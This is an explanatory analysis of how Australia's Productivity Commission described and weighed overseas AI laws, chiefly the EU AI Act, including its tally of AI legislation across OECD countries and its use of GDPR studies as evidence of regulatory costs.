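# How Australia's Productivity Commission assessed overseas AI regulation, including the EU AI Act

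## What the Commission published and how it described each overseas model

The Productivity Commission is the Australian Government's independent research and advisory body on economic, social and environmental questions. Between January 2024 and December 2025, it published three documents on how Australia should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). In each, it examined other governments' approaches, above all the European Union's AI Act, a single law that covers AI across the whole economy. Its advice, which changed little over the two years, was that Australia should rely on its existing laws and write AI-specific rules only where nothing else will work.

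Parliament created the Productivity Commission by statute in 1998, and although it sits in the Treasury portfolio, it reaches its own findings. The Commission says in a guide to its work that governments are "not obliged to follow the Commission's advice", but that they have accepted more of its recommendations than they have rejected. According to the Commission's *How we operate*, its statute requires it to consider productivity, reducing unnecessary regulation and, further down the list, the interests of the community generally, so it approached AI with a brief under which new regulation has to be justified.

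### The three documents

The earliest publication is *Making the most of the AI opportunity*, a short research paper the Productivity Commission released in January 2024. It is the paper on regulation in a set of three about AI. The Australian Government had just responded to a public consultation on safe and responsible AI, and the Commission offered a procedure for governments to follow before they write any new rule. When the Commission released the set, Commissioner Stephen King warned that "overzealous lawmaking" could put Australia out of step with the rest of the world.

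In December 2024 the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asked the Commission to hold five inquiries into productivity, including one on data and digital technology. That inquiry's interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), came out on 5 August 2025, and one of its four chapters is about AI. In its draft recommendations, the Commission said the government should finish reviewing existing laws for gaps that AI opens up, treat AI-specific regulation as a last resort, and pause its plan for "mandatory guardrails" until the reviews were complete. Announcing the report, the Commission again quoted King, who said that economy-wide rules aimed at AI "could see Australia fall behind the curve".

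The mandatory guardrails were ten duties that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed in September 2024 for organisations that develop or use AI in high-risk settings. Organisations would have had to test their models, plan for risks, be open with users and copyright owners, and certify that they complied. The department also proposed to treat any general-purpose AI model (the kind with many uses, such as those behind chatbots) as high-risk once its capability passed a threshold, which the department had not yet chosen.

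The Productivity Commission's final report, also titled *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), is dated 10 December 2025. By then the government had dropped the guardrails, so the report no longer recommended pausing them. It kept and expanded the last-resort recommendation. Recommendation 1.2 states that "AI-specific regulations should only be considered as a last resort". It limits them to uses of AI where governments cannot adapt existing frameworks far enough and where technology-neutral rules, which target a harm whatever technology causes it, are infeasible or inadequate. The restriction covers "whole-of-economy regulation such as the EU AI Act" and the earlier guardrails proposal.

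The August draft of this recommendation did not mention the EU and was slightly stricter, allowing AI-specific rules only where technology-neutral ones were "not feasible". The final wording also allows them where a technology-neutral rule is possible but would leave too much risk. This concession matters because a government can nearly always draft some technology-neutral rule, and the argument is usually about whether it would be enough.

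### The order of questions

In all three documents, the Commission asks policymakers to work through much the same questions in the same order. The first is how people use an AI system now or will use it in the near future. The second is whether that use raises the risk of serious harm above the real-world counterfactual, which is the level of harm that would occur if nobody used the AI. The Commission's 2024 example was the self-driving vehicle, which it would compare with a safe, licensed human driver rather than with a world of zero road deaths. Similarly, it would compare an AI diagnostic tool with a general practitioner working without one.

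The policymaker then works out who can control the risk, which may be the developer of a model, the firm that adapts it or the person who uses it, and whether existing law already covers it. The Commission's example was the use of AI to produce inaudible sounds that keep truck drivers at the wheel for too long, a danger it said the AI Act highlights. Australia already limits truck drivers' hours, so the Commission concluded that this use of AI is illegal there without any AI law. The example shows the reasoning well, but it is not a strong test of the Act. The Commission took it from a 2021 work by L. Sioli, *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, not from the text of the law. A cap on hours also would not protect a driver who is manipulated within the permitted hours.

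Where existing law falls short, the Commission wants governments to clarify or amend it before they write new rules. It calls the review that finds such shortfalls a gap analysis. The Treasury's gap analysis of the Australian Consumer Law found that the definition of "manufacturer" may need amending to clarify what each business in an AI supply chain owes to consumers. If amendment is not enough, the Commission wants governments to try a new technology-neutral rule. Its model is Australia's 2024 law on deepfake sexual material, which made it a crime to distribute sexual images of people, real or fake, without their consent.

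The Commission put AI-specific rules last. In 2024 it wanted each of them to have a regular review date, say every five years, when the government would either confirm or remove the rule. It also wanted governments to weigh the harm any new rule would prevent against the rule's drawbacks, including research that firms would no longer find worthwhile. It accepted that this would often leave some harm in place.

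The Commission's method depends on waiting. It wrote in 2024 that "effective regulation of AI requires patience", because nobody can foresee most uses of a general-purpose model. It thought that rules against predicted harms would either miss their target or cost more than they were worth. In a footnote, the Commission said that artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, "has not yet been developed", and put it outside the scope of the paper, which was about the uptake of existing tools.

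By 2025 the Commission was listing biological attacks and loss of control among the potential harms of AI, using categories from the *International AI Safety Report*. Its questions still began with a particular use of AI, which makes them awkward for judging rules that apply to a powerful model before anyone has settled on a use for it, as some EU rules do.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, mostly according to what people use them for. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives examples of each:

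- Unacceptable risk. The Act bans these practices outright. One is social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits.
- High risk. Firms may sell these systems if they meet strict duties. Software that sorts job applicants' CVs is an example. Its provider must assess and reduce risks, use good-quality data, keep logs and technical documents, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure.
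- Transparency risk, or limited risk. A chatbot's users must know that they are dealing with a machine.
- Minimal or no risk. The Act adds no rules for spam filters, or for the great majority of AI systems now in use.

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Risk levels* that the four levels apply only to AI systems, and that general-purpose models have separate requirements. (A model is the underlying engine, and a system is a product built on it.) Providers of general-purpose models have transparency and copyright duties, including publishing a summary of the content used for training. If a model may pose systemic risks because it is very capable or very widely used, its provider must also assess and mitigate those risks. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can demand documents, evaluate models, require corrections and impose fines.

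The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amending regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems and made the AI Office the sole supervisor, with some exceptions, of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose models. It also bans, from December 2026, AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

That European ban addresses nearly the same harm as the Australian deepfake law, but it applies to the tool. The Australian offence, as the Commission describes it, applies to the person who distributes an image, whatever tool produced it. A technology-neutral law cannot easily ban a tool, and an app that "undresses" people in photographs is objectionable for what it is built to do, even before anyone shares an image. A gap analysis should determine whether Australia also needs to regulate toolmakers.

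### How the Commission described the Act

The Commission's 2024 paper has a one-page box on the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and China. It presents the AI Act as a proposal that categorises AI by risk and attaches heavier duties to riskier systems, with "complex enforcement mechanisms". This description is broadly right, as is its mention of duties to disclose AI-generated content and to summarise copyrighted training data.

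The Commission wrote that the Act would ban systems posing an unacceptable risk, and gave "biometric surveillance or emotional recognition systems" as examples. The bans in the law the EU adopted are much narrower. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* limits the ban on emotion recognition to workplaces and educational institutions. In other settings, the European Commission classes emotion recognition as high-risk, so a firm may sell it subject to the duties above.

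The Act also bans some uses of facial recognition and regulates others. It prohibits the police from identifying people remotely and in real time in public spaces, with limited exceptions. It also bans the untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build face databases, and the use of biometrics to deduce certain protected characteristics. But a system that identifies a shoplifter after the event is on the European Commission's list of high-risk uses, so it is lawful if it complies with the rules for those uses. Anyone relying on the 2024 box would wrongly think the EU had outlawed two technologies entirely.

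The Commission was describing an unfinished law and said so. Its account stopped at the negotiating position that the European Parliament had confirmed in June 2023. The paper does not mention the provisional deal that negotiators for the Parliament and the Council struck on 9 December 2023, although its reference list shows that the Commission was still consulting sources on 18 December. Even so, there was no final text to summarise in January, because the Council did not formally adopt the Act until 21 May 2024. The mistake matters less because the Commission did not base its 2024 recommendations on the breadth of the bans.

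The box is also a little one-sided about how people received the Act. In it, the Commission reports that some AI developers found the proposal too burdensome, but quotes nobody in favour of it. The Commission did suggest that, although countries with looser rules could produce new models faster, buyers who care about reputation might take a strict regime as a "guarantee" against poor-quality AI.

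The EU AI Act was in force by August 2025, when the Productivity Commission listed it in a table of notable AI laws. The entry is correct about the four risk levels but wrong that every part of the Act would apply by August 2026. Even under the timetable at the time, the final date was 2 August 2027, which the European Commission gave in a proposal that November.

More seriously, the table's EU row omits the duties for general-purpose models, which had begun to apply on 2 August 2025, three days before the interim report came out. The Commission complained that the Australian guardrails would class such models as high-risk by default. The EU had already avoided that problem by giving these models separate duties and keeping the heaviest for those with systemic risks.

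### The other overseas models

The United Kingdom had no AI law in January 2024 and did not plan an equivalent of the EU's. The Commission called the UK's approach "decentralised and iterative". Existing sector regulators would use targeted measures to deal with AI in their own fields, and the government was considering a central body that they would have to consult before issuing guidance on AI. The UK government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles for all the regulators to apply, including safety, fairness and accountability. The Commission's box omits these principles, which makes the British model look more like simple delegation than it was.

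For the United States, the Commission described the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The Commission stressed the order's guidelines, standards and international cooperation, and noted that it did not sort uses of AI by risk as the EU does. This somewhat understates the order, which also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, about a year after the Commission published its paper.

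The US entry in the August 2025 table covers state regulation. The Commission singled out California, where many AI companies are based, and described a rule that requires developers to publish information about their training data. A footnote on federal policy mentions a new AI Action Plan and three executive orders, which aim among other things to remove regulatory barriers to AI. The footnote does not mention that an earlier order had been revoked.

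The Commission says China's approach "is characterised by state control". The box first gives the impression that every generative AI technology must pass a security test before release, but a few lines later it clarifies that the rules apply only to technologies that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. They exempt services for users outside China and services that companies and research institutions develop for their own use. By that description, China's regime is AI-specific but far from economy-wide, and it focuses mainly on what the Chinese public can see and do.

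The August 2025 table drops China and the UK and adds Canada and Japan. Canada's bill, like the EU Act, focused on high-impact systems. It set obligations for seven classes of use but stalled in parliament before the 2025 election. Japan's parliament approved an AI law in May 2025 that consists largely of goals. A new AI Strategy Centre can ask companies to cooperate, but those that refuse face no consequences.

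The UK is an odd omission. Its regulators apply their existing powers to AI, sector by sector, which is the closest overseas approach to what the Productivity Commission recommends for Australia. An account of how this was working in practice would have been more useful to Australian ministers than another stalled bill. The UK reappears in the AI chapter of the December 2025 report, but because of a private member's bill in the House of Lords. By then the Commission was looking for AI-specific legislation, so it had little to find in the UK, which regulates AI without any.

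## The Commission's count of AI laws in 38 OECD countries

The Productivity Commission's August 2025 interim report listed only a few notable laws. For the final report, the Commission checked all 38 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, and concluded that "there appears to be no international consensus on how to approach AI regulation". The Commission also wants Australia to be a "regulation taker", a country that keeps its AI rules consistent with those of the larger markets it trades with, but Australia has no single set of rules to adopt if those markets disagree.

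### How the Commission sorted the countries

The Commission counted only laws and bills that specifically govern AI and aim to reduce its risks, so it excluded laws that merely encourage investment. It weighted each country by its 2024 gross domestic product (GDP), using World Bank figures that adjust for price differences between countries.

The United States did not fit neatly into this scheme, because it had no federal AI law but four of its states had passed their own. The Commission therefore divided the American economy among the states and classified each one separately. The results were:

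- No law passed: 49% of OECD GDP. This group is made up of 13 countries, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and 46 US states. Some of these countries had a bill before parliament.
- Narrow law passed: 16%. This covers Japan, California, Texas and Utah. The Texan law deals mainly with the public sector and bans a few private uses, such as developing AI with the intent of committing crimes. Utah's is mostly about disclosure.
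- Broad-based law passed: 35%. This covers the 22 EU countries that belong to the OECD, South Korea and Colorado.

In a passage about the 38 countries, the Commission wrote that "almost half" do not have AI-specific regulation. Countries without such a law accounted for almost half of the group's GDP, but there were only 14 of them, or 37% of the 38, even if the United States is included.

### Other ways to count the same laws

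An appendix to the final report lists the GDP and population of every country and of the four US states. OECD GDP totals $85.1 trillion. Places with no AI law account for $41.8 trillion of it, those with a narrow law for $13.5 trillion and those with a broad-based law for $29.9 trillion. These amounts are 49%, 16% and 35% of the total, so the Commission's arithmetic is right.

The result depends heavily on the United States, though. The 46 US states without an AI law have a combined GDP of $21.5 trillion, which accounts for about 25 of the 49 percentage points. Without the United States, OECD GDP falls to $56.0 trillion, and the EU members and South Korea, which already had broad-based laws, produce $29.3 trillion of that, or 52%.

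| Method | No law | Narrow law | Broad-based law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, US split by state (the Commission's method) | 49% | 16% | 35% |
| GDP, US counted as one country with no law | 58% | 8% | 34% |
| GDP, US left out | 36% | 11% | 52% |
| Population, US split by state | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| Number of countries | 14 of 38 | 1 of 38 | 23 of 38 |
| Number of countries, EU counted once | 14 of 17 | 1 of 17 | 2 of 17 |

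(Percentages may not add to 100 because of rounding.)

GDP is a reasonable weight for the Commission's purpose, since a firm that exports AI products will care more about Germany's rules than Iceland's. Splitting the United States by state did not bias the result towards the Commission's advice. If the Commission had treated the country as a single place without an AI law, the share without an AI law would have been 58%.

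But GDP is a poor guide to whose rules shape the AI that Australians use. California has many AI companies, and its rules for developers can affect their products wherever they sell them, but it counts for less than 5% of the total. The other 46 states count for a quarter, even though the absence of a law in Ohio, for example, has little effect on how a Californian company builds a chatbot.

In 23 of the 38 OECD countries, a clear majority, the national government now works under a broad-based AI law. But 22 of those countries are EU members that share one Act, so the count is a much weaker measure of how many legislatures independently decided that such a law was a good idea. If the EU counts once, only two of 17 jurisdictions, the EU and South Korea, had chosen a national or supranational law of this kind.

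Leaving out the United States is a useful test of how much one country affects the result, but it would be a bad basis for policy because Australia imports a lot of its AI and American companies make many of the best-known models. The 52% figure does show that "no consensus" is largely a disagreement between the United States and the EU, rather than an even spread of 38 countries across the options.

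### Doubtful entries

Several of the Commission's classifications conflict with its own notes. It listed Norway among countries where a bill had been before parliament for less than 12 months, but the appendix says Norway's government had only released a draft for consultation. It put Switzerland in the same group, although Switzerland had no bill. According to the appendix, the Swiss plan was to ratify a Council of Europe treaty on AI, make limited changes to existing laws sector by sector, and keep general regulation to a few areas such as data protection.

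The count includes the United Kingdom because of a private member's bill in the House of Lords. The bill, which dates from March 2025, is weak evidence of Britain's plans because an individual legislator introduced it without the government's backing and it had not reached its second reading by December.

Canada's entry is wrong in a different way. The Commission classed its bill as introduced but not yet passed, although it notes in a footnote that the bill's passage ended when parliament was prorogued (its session closed) before the 2025 election. The Commission also listed Mexico's bill among those more than 12 months old, but the bill dates from April 2025 and was eight months old.

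These mistakes don't affect the 49% figure, which depends only on enacted laws, but they overstate how much legislation was on the way. Moving Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Canada to the group with no bill raises that group's share of OECD GDP from about 29% (the Commission gives 28%) to 38%. The errors mostly weaken the Commission's case, because they make governments look keener on AI laws than they were. Norway is an exception, since its draft was meant to align the country with the EU Act.

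The classification of Japan could change the main result. The appendix says Japan's law has been described as "broad" and "high-level", but the Commission classified it as narrow, presumably because it mostly sets goals without penalties. That reason concerns the law's strength, although the category is named for scope. If the Commission had classified the law by scope alone, broad-based laws would cover 43% of OECD GDP, or 64% if the United States is excluded.

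This is more a limit of the method than a mistake, because a single label has to describe both how much of the economy a law covers and how much the law requires.

### From "rare" to "no consensus"

The Productivity Commission had described overseas AI regulation differently in its interim report four months earlier. It titled the report's table "AI specific regulation is relatively rare globally" and wrote that, since the EU passed its Act, there had been "few signs that the rest of the world will follow suit".

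The Commission's account left out South Korea, whose National Assembly had passed the AI Basic Act, a broad-based law, on 26 December 2024, more than seven months before the interim report came out. The omission was important because South Korea was the clearest example of a country outside the EU passing such a law, which the Commission said few were doing. The table also left out Colorado's law of May 2024.

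The description "rare globally" was wrong for the OECD, where 23 of the 38 members already had a broad-based law in August 2025, according to the Commission's later figures, although many of the duties had not yet begun. It may have been defensible for the world as a whole, since most countries are outside the OECD and the Commission did not count them.

The final report added South Korea and Colorado and dropped the word "rare". The heading above the discussion changed from saying in August that Australia's response "should be consistent with overseas peers" to saying in December that a lack of consensus complicated such consistency. Despite this change in the evidence, the advice to treat AI-specific rules as a last resort stayed almost the same, which suggests that it never rested mainly on the international comparison.

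### The laws in December 2026

A year later, the EU's law is stricter for the makers of AI models, but its rules for most high-risk uses have been delayed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the law and is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates. Duties for high-risk uses such as sorting job applications will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of the original date of 2 August 2026 listed in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Duties for high-risk AI built into products that the EU already regulates will follow on 2 August 2028. The part of the Act most like Australia's abandoned guardrails has therefore not yet been tested.

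The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* adds that the AI Office can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. But the document presents these powers as a fallback. The office prefers to start with technical talks, which it had already been holding with providers for a year.

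South Korea's law took effect on 22 January 2026. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, reported that it made the country the second jurisdiction with a comprehensive regime. The US government's export agency sets out the requirements in the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*:

- Companies must tell users in advance when a service uses generative or high-impact AI, and may have to label what the AI produces.
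- Operators of high-impact AI may need risk management plans, human oversight and records.
- Developers of very large systems may have to identify and reduce risks. The criteria include training that used more than 10²⁶ calculations.
- Large foreign companies without a Korean office may have to appoint a local representative. One trigger is an average of a million daily users in the country.

The Korean government describes its approach as "minimum regulation" and is generally holding off on investigations and fines for at least the first year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life. The International Trade Administration calls the EU's model more prescriptive. The Commission's table puts both laws in one group, which is fair given their breadth but doesn't show how differently they would affect a company.

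In November 2026, South Korea's national AI strategy committee also adopted a rule about future legislation. Kim (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*, reported that the government will amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before it writes new AI laws, except in defence and security. This sounds like the Productivity Commission's advice, but South Korea already has a broad AI law, which is one of the laws it intends to amend.

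Colorado's 2024 AI law, which the Commission counted as broad-based because it "legislates using risk levels", never took effect. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law no longer requires impact assessments, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that it also drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

The remaining rules give rights to people when software helps make decisions about them. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists the decisions it covers, including those about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. From 1 January 2027, organisations must tell people when they use such software. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation must explain the software's role within 30 days, and the person can ask for a meaningful human review. A legal challenge by the AI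 company x.AI, pending when the governor signed the law, could delay the start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The new Colorado law applies to any technology, whether or not it is AI, that processes personal data and uses computation to help decide something about a person. This definition brings Colorado a little closer to the technology-neutral rules that the Commission favours. The law is now narrow on the Commission's scale, but that change moves less than one percentage point of OECD GDP from one category to another.

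The Trump administration has been trying to override state AI laws. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) cites this campaign and the EU's delay as signs of the concern about overregulation that led Colorado to reconsider. If the administration overrode all of the state laws and no federal AI law replaced them, the whole American economy would move into the no-law group, raising its share to 58%.

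In December 2025 the Productivity Commission found no sign of when Canada might revive its bill or write another, and the British bill was not progressing. Even if both countries passed broad-based laws, countries with such laws would still account for only about 43% of OECD GDP.

The finding of "no consensus" therefore still holds in December 2026, at least on whether to adopt a broad-based AI law. With Colorado reclassified, the shares are 49% for no law, 16–17% for a narrow law and 34% for a broad-based one. Only the United States could change these shares much by itself.

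The finding is less secure for particular kinds of rule. The EU, South Korea and California all impose duties specifically on developers of the most advanced models, whatever people later use those models for, though their requirements differ. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers catastrophic risks, and the Commission's table separates California from the other two because its law is narrow. Together the three account for 39% of OECD GDP.

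## The evidence behind the warning against prescriptive rules

As evidence that an EU-style AI law would cost too much, the Productivity Commission cited studies of an older EU law, statements from Australian businesses, and examples of harms that existing law already covers.

The Commission thinks AI will probably raise Australia's multifactor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by more than 2.3% over ten years. It roughly estimates that this would add about $116 billion to GDP. It warned that burdensome rules could reduce this gain, although it accepted that "some stifling of innovation is the unavoidable cost of adequate consumer protection". The $116 billion figure is an estimate of what AI might add and doesn't measure how much a particular law would take away.

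### The studies of the GDPR

The older law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data of people in the EU since 25 May 2018. Firms must keep the data secure, record what they do with it, and correct or delete it on request. Fines can reach 4% of a firm's worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is greater.

In its final report, the Commission lists the law's economic effects in a box. Relative to the United States, European firms cut their data storage by 26% and technology venture investment fell by 24%. The profits of data-intensive European firms fell by 1.9 percentage points, and the number of new apps entering the global market halved. The Commission also cites a survey in which firms with at least 5,000 employees spent an average of more than US$3 million on the transition, and another source that found the burden was proportionally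 heavier for smaller firms.

The storage figure comes from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), which used the records of about 37,000 customers of a large cloud-computing provider. The paper compared firms that used only European data centres with similar firms in the same industry that used only American ones, from July 2015 to March 2020. The two groups followed similar trends until the GDPR took effect. Two years later, the European firms were storing 26% less data and doing 15% less computing, relative to the American firms.

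Some of the fall in stored data may be an intended effect of the GDPR rather than a loss, because one purpose of a privacy law is to make firms more careful about the personal data they keep. In a revision from February 2026, two months after the Commission's report, Demirer and colleagues estimated that the GDPR raised the cost of data by 22% on average. But because data is a small part of what firms spend, their variable production costs rose by only about 0.1% in manufacturing and 0.6% in software.

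That still comes to €18.1 billion a year across the industries studied, and the cost of data rose less for larger firms. The estimate leaves out any effect on innovation, which was the Commission's main worry.

The research on venture capital is more relevant to innovation. In *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) summarised their work on deals from 2014 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the number of monthly deals for European ventures fell by 26.1% relative to American ones. They found a similarly large fall relative to the rest of the world, a group that included Australia. The Commission took its 24% figure from another article the three economists published in 2021.

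Foreign investors cut back the most, making 22% fewer deals with European technology firms, compared with 12% fewer for investors from the same country as the firm. Jia and colleagues thought a country more reliant on foreign investment might therefore lose more venture capital if it tightened its data rules. This would matter for Australia if its start-ups depend heavily on foreign money, but the economists warned that it is "difficult to generalize the results outside our statistical framework".

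A later study makes a general European downturn a less likely explanation. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) compared industries that were more and less exposed to data rules, in both Europe and the United States. In the more exposed European industries, financing rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19.2% in relative terms.

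These comparisons may still overstate Europe's loss. If an investor backs an American start-up instead of a European one, the gap between the two regions grows by two deals even though Europe loses only one.

The app study has the weakest design of the three. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019 and found that new app entry fell by 47.2%. The study had no proper comparison group, because the GDPR covers any app that processes the personal data of EU residents, wherever its developer is.

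Entry also fell by about half in Apple's store, so a change in Google's policies is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the decline started before the GDPR took effect. Janßen and colleagues attribute the early start to developers anticipating the law, which is plausible, but developers running out of new ideas could have produced the same pattern.

The same paper also reports that the GDPR drove out about a third of existing apps. This result is less reliable, because Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at around the same time. The Commission sensibly used only the figure for new apps.

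Janßen and colleagues gathered more direct evidence in October 2019, when they surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These effects are real but look smaller than a halving of the market. The survey could not reach developers who had already given up, so it may understate the damage.

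The Commission acknowledged that most of the evidence is short-term and that firms may have adapted since. It added that changes in market concentration may explain some of the effects, although not the overall results. It also noted that the GDPR affected many American firms, so comparisons with the United States would understate its cost. These caveats are reasonable, but they all concern the size of the costs, and the box does not cover what Europeans gained in privacy.

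### What businesses told the inquiry

The Commission also argued that a government can discourage investment merely by threatening to regulate, if firms cannot tell what the rules will be. The Commission supported this with statements from three organisations:

- The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), which represents technology companies, described a "wait-and-see" effect that was dampening investment. It preferred existing law, and said any new laws should cover only high-risk uses until the development of AI was clearer.
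- MYOB, an accounting software company, was concerned about developing and deploying AI while the rules remained unclear. It wanted to know what was happening with the government's proposed guardrails and when.
- Montu, a medicinal cannabis company, said uncertainty about guidelines and liability was making firms hesitate to adopt AI. Its main concern was that government might restrict AI in health care without properly consulting the sector.

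MYOB asked who in the supply chain would bear the legal risk and which settings would count as high-risk. The government could have settled those questions either by finishing the law or by dropping it, so MYOB's complaint is not really an argument against the guardrails. Montu worried about excessive regulation, but it also said that having no clear regulation "creates risks of its own". Only the AIIA clearly favoured the Commission's approach, though it left room for a law on high-risk uses.

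The Commission quotes no figure from any of the three for investment delayed or lost. In its final report, it said that Australian businesses compared poorly with those overseas on AI adoption and investment, but that it was "uncertain how strongly this relates to policy settings". It suggested that Australia's low overall rate of business investment might be part of the reason.

Differences between Australian firms also suggest that regulation is not the main obstacle to adopting AI. In early 2025, 82% of firms with 200 to 500 employees had adopted AI, compared with 33% of firms with fewer than five. Both groups faced the same uncertainty about the guardrails. Money and expertise seem more likely to explain such a large gap, though small firms may find uncertainty harder to manage.

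The GDPR partly tests the argument because it took effect two years after it was adopted. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, the journal version of Jia, Jin and Wagman's research, reports considerably smaller effects on venture investment during those two years than after the law took effect. Investors seem to have reacted more to the law in operation than to the wait. The parallel with Australia is loose, however, because European investors could read the final text while they waited, whereas Australian firms did not know whether there would be a law at all.

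The Commission adds that new AI rules create uncertainty, because courts may have to interpret them and they may overlap with other laws. But relying on existing law also leaves firms uncertain. Reviews of consumer law and medical device law both found it unclear how the term "manufacturer" applies to AI, and it will remain unclear until Parliament or a court settles it.

### When existing law already covers the harm

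The Commission's simplest example of duplication is the use of inaudible sounds to keep truck drivers driving. In its view, Australia's limits on driving hours already cover this danger, so a special ban on the technique would add little.

The truck-driver example shows that an AI-specific ban can be redundant, but not that it would be a burden. A freight company that had never considered doing what the ban prohibits would have nothing to change, so the ban would cost little. Duplication becomes expensive when the law requires firms to test, document and certify their products, because they may have to do the same work for two regulators.

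Medical devices are a better example. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), Australia's medical device regulator, published a review of its legislation in 2025. According to the Commission, the TGA found the law "largely appropriate" for the growing use of AI, and mapped its review to the government's work on the guardrails. The Commission cites this work as evidence that similar requirements already apply to medical devices. If the guardrails had applied as well, a company with an AI diagnostic tool would have had to complete a second set of paperwork, possibly without making patients any safer.

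The review did not find the existing law entirely adequate. Besides "manufacturer", the TGA thought the definition of "sponsor" might need amending, and it called for more review and consultation in many of its findings.

Medical devices are also a favourable example for the Commission because a specialist regulator sets safety requirements before companies can sell them. Australian law prohibits employers from discriminating, whatever tool they use, but no regulator has to approve recruitment software before it is sold. Compulsory testing and record-keeping would therefore have added much more in recruitment than in medicine. To avoid duplication, the government could have exempted medical devices from the guardrails and still applied the guardrails to recruitment software.

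### The three objections to the guardrails

Duplication was part of the Commission's broader case against the guardrails, the ten proposed duties for high-risk AI that the government dropped in 2025. The Commission objected that the proposal covered every high-risk use without considering whether existing laws, or new technology-neutral ones, could manage the risk. This is a strong objection to the government's process, because without a gap analysis the government could not tell firms how the new duties would fit with their existing ones.

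The Commission also objected that the proposal would have classed every general-purpose model above an unspecified technical threshold as high-risk. It thought this might capture common tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. It was right that the category was too vague, but the government could have fixed the drafting by setting a high threshold or, like the EU, writing separate duties for these models.

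The Commission's remaining, more fundamental objection was that the guardrails regulated processes such as testing and risk management, when the law should target outcomes. The guardrails would therefore "not directly prevent harm". A company could complete every required test and still release a harmful product.

But governments often regulate before any harm occurs, especially when compensation afterwards would be a poor substitute for safety. The Commission itself cites Australia's requirement that imported vehicle models meet design rules before anyone can drive them on its roads. The government imposed this requirement because it judged that technology-neutral rules would not deal adequately with design defects.

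The Commission also praised the guardrails as voluntary guidelines, calling them "reasonable risk management processes" that were especially valuable for smaller businesses. If testing an AI system makes it safer when a company tests voluntarily, a legal duty to test should usually have some benefit too. The case for such a duty depends on whether that benefit would justify the cost of making everyone comply and prove it.

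The Commission reports that larger organisations said they already followed practices similar to the proposed guardrails. If so, most of the extra work, apart from the new requirement to certify compliance, would have fallen on smaller firms. Some submissions argued that binding guardrails were necessary to enforce existing law against opaque AI systems, but the Commission replied that this was not true of every law.

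### From a privacy law to an AI law

The GDPR studies are the only part of this evidence that estimates the cost of regulation, so the strength of the case against the AI Act depends largely on how similar the two laws are. Both can apply to companies outside Europe, and both allow fines based on worldwide turnover. Both also require firms to assess risks and keep records, and a small company has to spread the cost of that work over fewer sales. The AI Act will probably have at least some of the effects that researchers found for the GDPR.

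The GDPR is much broader, though, because it applies to businesses that handle personal data, which nearly every business does. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate that it affects more than 20 million firms, and their data on fines include a restaurant and a jewellery manufacturer. The AI Act adds no rules for most AI systems, so its costs should be more concentrated. But a company that makes a high-risk system could easily face higher costs than it does under the GDPR.

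The two laws also affect businesses differently. The GDPR restricted something that many digital companies were selling. In the German survey by Janßen and colleagues, 38% of the developers who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen under the new rules. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems mostly make a product more expensive to develop and sell, without removing its main source of income. There is little reason to expect the halving of app entry, in particular, to recur under the AI Act.

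A larger gap in the evidence is the value of what the GDPR protects. Demirer and colleagues state that their results do not address the benefits of privacy regulation. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive after the law took effect, partly continuing an earlier trend, but left policymakers to weigh such gains against the costs. Neither study could therefore show that the GDPR did more harm than good, let alone that an AI law would.

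The benefits of an AI law would be different anyway. They might include fewer qualified people missing out on jobs because of faulty recruitment software, or fewer patients being misdiagnosed. Regulation might even encourage AI use, since the Commission itself says that consistent and reliable regulation can promote trust and make businesses more willing to invest.

Lost investment is only a partial measure of a law's merits. Jia and colleagues compare data regulation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country may attract more investment by keeping its rules lax, even if all would be better off under shared strict rules. A country that adopts strict rules on its own still loses the investment that moves elsewhere, but the dilemma makes international agreement more valuable than the European investment figures alone would suggest.

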